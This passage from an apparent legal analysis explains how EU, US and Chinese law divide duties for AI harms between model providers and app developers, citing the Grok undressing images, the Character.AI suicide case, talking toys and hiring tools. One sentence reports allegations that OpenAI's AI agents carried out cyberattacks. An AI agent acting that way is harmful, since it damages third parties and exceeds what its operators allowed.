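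The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Omnibus itself, help explain the ban and guide courts, but create no duties. They list possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A usage policy can therefore help a company comply, but a written rule alone would hardly meet Article 5's requirement to "reliably prevent" the pictures. For companies that keep control of a system, for instance by running it on a website, the recitals suggest methods for tracking and reporting misuse. For this one kind of abuse, the law comes close to requiring an app's maker to enforce its own rules.

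Uncensored AI is an iPhone app that used xAI's model to digitally undress a woman. If its developer offered it in the EU, the developer would be the system's provider under the AI Act. Ignorance of what the model could do would probably be a poor defence, because the ban depends on what is reasonably foreseeable and one plain request was enough to get this result. xAI would be responsible for its own Grok app. It is less clear whether xAI would also be responsible for other companies' apps, because the ban covers systems and xAI may be supplying only a model.

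The ban also doesn't cover some of the images that prompted it. Grok's users made pictures that put women in bikinis or underwear, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. A private person who makes a fake nude of an ex-partner probably isn't a deployer under the AI Act, so any punishment would have to come from other laws, such as criminal law.

### How a usage policy can shift legal duties

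A usage policy can affect whether a general-purpose product like ChatGPT counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose considering everything a company publishes about its system, including its usage policy and advertising. The Commission would treat the system as high-risk if this material presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

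Model providers would therefore have a strong reason to forbid high-risk uses in writing. Under the draft, a ban in the terms of service doesn't help a company whose examples or marketing promote the forbidden use. But the draft doesn't expressly require the company to look for customers who ignore the ban, so a company could apparently rely on a rule it rarely enforces, provided its marketing is consistent with the rule.

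Under Article 25, a company that turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes the AI Act provider of the new system. The amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the original provider to help that company by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore remove a developer's right to this information by adding one sentence to its usage policy.

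A model provider shifts even more responsibility to developers if it excludes the EU altogether. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a developer outside the EU, and the developer then sells a product containing it in the EU. The American company is normally the model's provider under the AI Act. But if it has excluded EU use in a "clear and unequivocal way", the developer becomes the provider instead, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer would then have to publish a summary of training data it may never have seen. It can avoid this harsh result by respecting the exclusion.

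Developers can also become the AI Act provider of a model by changing it substantially. The 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations for the modification. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer can therefore face a stricter test when the original provider keeps the figure secret. For a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train, the fallback threshold is a tenth of the usual one.

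A developer whose modification passes the threshold generally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the developer also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission expects few modifications to pass the threshold at present.

Neither set of guidelines is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

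### A CV-screening tool built in Germany

Suppose a German firm with 40 staff and €6 million in yearly revenue sells a recruitment tool. An employer uploads a job description and 200 CVs. The tool sends them through an API to an American company's model, with instructions to compare the candidates, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The model provider's usage policy restricts this kind of use.

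In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) analyses almost the same case and concludes that the firm becomes the AI Act provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general-purpose product a high-risk purpose. The firm probably can't rely on the exemption for tools that only prepare for a human decision, because the exemption doesn't cover profiling, and scoring people on their skills and careers is very likely profiling.

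Once the rules apply, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, check its data, write technical documentation, design it for human oversight and assess whether it complies. The usage policy does not change these duties, but it may determine how much help the firm gets from the model provider.

If the policy bans all use in hiring, the model provider can rely on the exception in Article 25 and refuse to help. The firm has broken its contract and could lose API access at any time. Breaking the policy carries no penalty under the Act, but the firm still has to prove that its tool is accurate and fair, without the model provider's documentation of known failures.

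If the policy instead allows use in hiring with human review, as Anthropic's does, it is hard to argue that the model provider has clearly excluded high-risk use, because it has set conditions for that use. The model provider would then have to cooperate, so a strict ban can leave it with fewer legal duties than conditional permission.

The firm could also cite Article 25(4), which requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no exception for uses the supplier has forbidden. The American company could reasonably reply that it can't be expected to sign an agreement about a use it prohibits and may not know about, but the text contains no such exception. A firm that hid its purpose when it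 signed up would have weak grounds for complaint.

Retraining the model on 100,000 old CVs might take about 10²⁰ calculations. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵, the firm would normally have to use about 100,000 times as many calculations for retraining to become the model's provider under the AI Act.

Employers that buy the hiring tool are deployers under the AI Act. They must oversee the tool and tell applicants they are using it. A rejected applicant can complain to a regulator and, if the Act's conditions are met, ask the employer to explain the decision.

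These high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027. If the firm starts selling the tool before then, it can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the firm must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Switching to a newer model might count as a significant change. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a model swap considerably alters a hiring tool's accuracy, and finds that the answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the update. API companies regularly retire old models, so the German firm may not keep its design unchanged for long.

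### When the rules apply and who supervises them

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission fines for their AI Act providers; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on undressing tools and on generating child sexual abuse material; marking of output from older systems |
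| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as education and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also makes it the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of systems within very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and its underlying model. For the German recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises the American model and a German authority supervises the product.

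This division could have mattered in the Grok case. The AI Office is responsible for xAI's own Grok app, but a national authority would normally be responsible for another developer's app that uses the same model. That authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model.

Since August the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can inspect a company's offices, demand access and order the company to keep data, according to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Office could use such an order to make a company store the prompts of customers with zero data retention.

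The AI Office must also tell a company its preliminary findings before deciding on a fine. It must publish the decision and name the company, which can challenge the decision in court. A developer that OpenAI suspends by mistake has much weaker protection.

EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives these maximum fines:

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as offering an undressing tool | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
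| Most other duties for systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving regulators misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is the higher figure for a large company and the lower figure for a small one. The German firm could therefore owe at most €180,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. A model provider with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million for refusing to cooperate under Article 25. The limit seems too low for small companies that deliberately break the law. An undressing app with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000, less than Mastercard's usual $200,000 penalty for illegal sales, though regulators could also order the app off the market.

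In the first year of the rules for general-purpose models, the Commission relied on cooperation. It promised to treat companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. In May 2026 it said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their latest models, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Many EU countries were also late in setting up national authorities, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Regulators therefore cannot yet enforce most of the Act's duties on application developers.

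### Objections to this division of duties

Schnurr mainly worries that ordinary employers could become providers under the AI Act without realising it. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general chatbot, and someone in HR uses it to compare applicants' degrees and experience. The company may have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't built a recruitment product. If regulators set a low threshold for this, many businesses would have duties meant for software makers.

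Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, but they aren't responsible for its content. The worry is reasonable, but a high bar would let an employer avoid the rules by pasting 200 CVs into a general chatbot instead of buying a recruitment tool, and the applicants would be just as exposed to a bad ranking. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could draw the line more clearly.

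AI agents raise a harder problem because an agent with access to a company's files might start assessing employees during a broader task, although nobody chose to use it for that purpose. Schnurr argues that Article 25 doesn't suit such cases, because it assumes that somebody deliberately changed the system's purpose. Anthropic's and Google's own rules are clearer, since both make the developer responsible for what an agent does, but they protect the model provider and give the employee no rights.

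Risks can also arise between systems even when nobody has substantially changed any of them. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that scores patients' risk before surgery, and other companies' systems use the scores to guide anaesthesia and set alarms on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested on the old scores and now works less well. This makes the patient less safe, even though each company may have met its own duties.

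The think tank CERRE (2025), which also published Schnurr's paper, objects that the Act "barely contemplates" the cloud and model platforms that now distribute many models. These platforms can matter a great deal for enforcement. On Bedrock, for example, Amazon rather than Anthropic keeps any stored requests. Yet the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the company that developed a model as its AI Act provider, even if it distributes the model through another company's platform. CERRE proposes "value-chain neutrality", with closer cooperation and more information-sharing after a product's release.

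The Act's duty to make a written agreement, in Article 25(4), covers suppliers of "services" as well as models, so a cloud platform that serves the German recruitment firm may have to promise the firm certain information. But this applies only to high-risk systems, and the information goes to the developer, so the duty doesn't require Amazon to tell Anthropic about a customer's violations.

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* analyses the division of duties using four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under these principles, Amazon's control over the stored requests would be a good reason to give it some responsibility for detecting abuse, even though Anthropic wrote the rules. A small developer may benefit from a model without being able to examine it, which is a reason to make the model provider share what it knows.

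Lawmakers accepted part of this argument in 2026. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March to extend the cooperation duty to model providers and to penalise companies that break it. The final law names AI models in Article 25(4) and allows fines for breaking either of the article's cooperation duties. It also keeps the exception for companies that clearly forbid high-risk use.

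There is a decent case for that exception, since a model provider that considers its model too unreliable for hiring shouldn't have to help someone build a hiring tool with it. But the exception also lets the provider withhold information about the model's failures from a developer that builds one anyway. Job applicants, who had no say in either company's decision, then bear much of the risk.

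## What liability law and rules in the United States and China add

OpenAI's contract can make a tutoring company cover OpenAI's legal costs, but it can't stop an injured student from suing OpenAI, because liability law gives people claims against companies they never dealt with. Most of the newer US rules put duties on the business closest to the user. China also requires companies to act against users who break the law.

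### The EU's new product liability rules

In most injury claims, the victim has to prove that somebody was careless. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay if its defective product hurts someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

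Suppose a toymaker starts selling a talking bear in the EU in 2027. The bear uses another company's model through an API, and it persuades a child to do something dangerous. The toymaker is the bear's manufacturer, and the model provider probably counts as the manufacturer of a component. The directive defines "component" to include a digital service without which a product couldn't perform one of its functions, and the bear can't talk without the model, even though no copy of the model is inside it.

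The model provider is liable if a defect in its model made the bear defective. The toymaker is liable for any defect in the bear, including one that came from the model. If both are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A model that answers questions about knives frankly may be safe enough in a writing tool for adults but not in a toy. The model provider has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the toy's design or from the toymaker's instructions. As evidence, it could point to other toys that use the same model and deflect questions about knives.

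A usage policy that requires developers to protect minors would help with this defence but might not be enough. Many toy sellers already claim to use OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could hardly call toys an unforeseeable use of its models.

No contract can limit what a company owes the injured person. A provider that paid the family could probably try to recover the money from the toymaker under an indemnity. The directive lets a small software supplier and a manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't recover such costs from the supplier. That helps a small supplier to a large manufacturer, but in AI a small toymaker often relies on a very large supplier.

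### What the EU rules leave out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so the phishing victim who lost $8,000 would get nothing under it, and neither would a job applicant whom a hiring tool ranked unfairly. The classmate in the tutoring example would have a claim only if the tutor was defective and the abuse caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

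Proof may also be difficult. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the company has to disclose only evidence it has, so a model provider with zero data retention may have no conversation to hand over. The directive partly makes up for this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

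A directive also has to become national law before people can normally use it against a private company. Germany's Bundestag passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Victims there may have to rely on the older law for a while.

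The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new AI liability law, while a leading centre-right member argues that the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). For now, each country's own law governs losses that the product rules don't cover.

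### Garcia v. Character Technologies

US courts have considered a similar claim against a supplier. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became heavily attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. He died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

Google didn't run Character.AI, and Garcia's case against it rested on its close history with the app's developer, Character Technologies. The developer's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google declined to release. They left in 2021 to start the company, and Google later supplied it with cloud computing. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that Google had first built the model underlying Character.AI,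 and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised chips.

In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the court allowed the claim that Google was a "component part manufacturer" to go forward. Under Florida law, there are two ways to make such a company pay:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The company substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

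The court held that Google would not be a supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed its own technology and was heavily involved in making the app work. The alleged defect was that the chatbots seemed too human, which led Sewell to read too much into their words.

Google rejected this account. Its spokesperson told Law360 that the company had no role in designing or running the app and had made none of its components (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The ruling didn't decide who was right, because at that stage a court has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true. The court also declined, for now, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the US Constitution protects.

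No court went on to decide the question. In January 2026 Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They didn't disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, although regulators were also investigating chatbots at the time.

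### What the ruling means for an ordinary model provider

An ordinary API provider has a weaker defense than Google in one respect and a stronger one in another. It plainly supplies a component, because its model writes the answers, whereas Google denied supplying anything. But it usually has little to do with the design of each app. The Florida court cited an earlier case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker did not count as substantial participation. A plaintiff suing a typical API provider would therefore usually have to show that the model itself was defective.

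This is hard to show for a general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the component doctrine fits such models poorly because the doctrine depends on the component and the finished product remaining separate. A developer's instructions and further training can change how the model behaves. If a toymaker tells a model to play a flirtatious character, it is hard to tell whether the model or the instructions were defective.

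The court also let Garcia proceed with her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help, so overlooking warning signs or providing routine services isn't enough. The court contrasted Google's tailored cloud services with Twitter's service, which was open to everyone. The Supreme Court had held that providing that service didn't make Twitter responsible for a terrorist attack by Islamic State. Standard API access looks more like Twitter's service, while a custom partnership looks more like Google's.

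The knowledge requirement gives model providers a reason not to read their customers' flagged conversations. A provider that reads them is more likely to learn about a dangerous app, and it then takes a legal risk if it keeps serving the app. Outside reports weaken this incentive because they make it harder for a provider to deny knowing about the danger. After PIRG published its tests of FoloToy's bear, OpenAI could no longer have claimed ignorance, which gave it a legal reason to act quickly as well as a reputational one.

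California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents allegedly carried out cyberattacks (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The case may clarify what safeguards a model provider owes the public. But it concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its own models, so it may not settle what a provider owes people harmed by a customer's app.

### California's rule for companion chatbots

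California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) puts its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model is an operator. The model provider probably isn't, unless it also offers such a chatbot directly to users.

The operator must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. To run the chatbot, it must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, it must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

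The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and simple voice assistants that are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A talking bear that a child treats as a friend would probably not be exempt. A maths tutor is harder to classify, since the law doesn't mention education and some tutors are designed to encourage students and remember them.

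Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. Ten missed reminders would cost the operator at least $10,000 if a court counted each one separately. The right to sue gives users a direct claim against an application developer, which they don't get from a model provider's usage policy.

The extra duties for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, so an operator may prefer not to ask. In September 2026, California's governor signed more child safety bills, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

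### No blaming the AI

Since January 2026, another California law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers model providers, application developers and businesses that use their products.

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger wrong information about fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this argument.

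California's rule only stops model providers and app developers from blaming the software for harm. It doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't before. A plaintiff still has to establish a claim, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it. They can also argue that someone else was at fault, according to AGORA's summary. A model provider and an app's developer can therefore still blame each other.

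### Colorado and hiring tools

Colorado's rules cover AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They divide duties between developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them. The state's 2024 law would have required both to take reasonable care against discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

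The new law still divides duties between developers and deployers. Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use the system on them, explain adverse decisions, and offer a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool would therefore owe these duties to the applicant, while the tool's maker would mostly owe information to the employer.

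Older discrimination laws may still apply directly to the application developer. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. If that theory succeeds, a developer could be liable to job applicants it has never dealt with.

### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

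The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has taken both sides on whether an application developer is responsible for what its users write. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that included a tool for generating customer reviews. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that a user could type a few words and get a detailed review full of invented specifics. It also alleged that some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews, and a few tens of thousands.

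The FTC accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive consumers, not of posting fake reviews itself. In December 2024 the commission approved an order that banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

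Ferguson became the FTC's chairman the next month, and in December 2025 the commission set the order aside. The commission found that the complaint didn't show a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

Ferguson had a reasonable point, because an honest customer may want help writing a review of a hotel they stayed in. The FTC had not shown that the reviews its complaint described were ever posted. But the original complaint was also partly reasonable, since few honest customers need thousands of reviews, and Rytr could see how many each account produced. A monthly limit might have stopped most of the abuse without banning the tool.

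The withdrawal makes the current FTC less likely to pursue application developers for their users' deception, though a future commission could return to the earlier view. It doesn't protect developers from state prosecutors or private lawsuits, and it doesn't protect a developer that deceives people itself, for example by falsely advertising that its toy is safe for children.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a general law that divides responsibility for AI between model providers and application developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective designs and for failing to warn users of dangers. A deployer could be treated as a developer if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system.

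The GUARD Act, the bill on age checks for chatbots, would instead put most of its duties on whoever offers a chatbot to the public, so the two bills would affect FoloToy and OpenAI quite differently. Neither is law, and Congress may also override some state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy, but an executive order can't repeal them.

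### China makes providers act against users

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, define a "provider" as anyone who uses the technology to offer services, including through an API. Both a model company that sells API access and a business that builds a public app on it can therefore be providers. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China but not to companies that only use AI internally.

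Providers are responsible for the content their services generate. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, remove it, improve the model and report it to the authorities. If they find someone using the service for illegal activities, they must warn that user or restrict, suspend or end their service, keep records, and report the matter. They must also offer a way to complain.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee made this more concrete by calling for providers to take measures such as suspending a user who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, such as by phone number, before letting them publish. Banned users may therefore find it harder to return in China than on services that require only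 an email address.

Services that could influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Apps that directly call a model that has completed this process can use a simpler registration with the local internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 105 apps or features the simpler registration. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. In the United States, by contrast, PIRG had to rely on toymakers' doubtful claims about their models.

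In the phishing example, a Chinese marketing app that discovered the scheme would have to act against the user and report it, while an American one could generally close the account without telling anyone. China's approach is better for fraud victims, but the same measures also enforce political censorship, because they ban content that undermines state power or national unity as well as fraud. A company that risks punishment for missing banned content will tend to block too much, and a user reported for a political joke has far more to lose than one whom OpenAI suspends by mistake.

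### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Who is answerable | What they must do | Must they act against users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Makers of the product and of a defective component | Compensate injured people | No |
| California companion chatbot law | Operator | Disclose the AI, prevent self-harm content, protect known minors | No |
| California rule on AI autonomy | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Defend a lawsuit without blaming the AI | No |
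| Colorado, from January 2027 | Developer and deployer | Developer informs deployer; deployer informs people and offers review | No |
| China's 2023 measures | Anyone offering the service, including through an API | Stop illegal content, handle complaints, report violations | Yes |

The EU and US rules let companies decide how to police their users, provided the result is safe enough or the required notices appear. This flexibility suits businesses as different as a toymaker and a recruitment firm, but it also means a careless developer may do nothing until someone is hurt and can afford to sue.

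Each approach also has to work even though no single party knows everything. Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, while also holding suppliers responsible according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The EU's component rule partly does this, because a model provider is liable only if its own model was defective. China's definition is simpler, since neither company can say the other is the only provider, but the two may duplicate each other's checks.

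Williams and colleagues, who focus on developers that modify models, expect that governments will need to regulate model providers because there are too many developers to supervise closely. They would add duties for developers only where developers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This makes sense for a model that could help design a weapon, since the provider can test the model once for everybody, but it works less well for a children's toy, where much of the danger comes from the toy itself, which the provider may never have seen.
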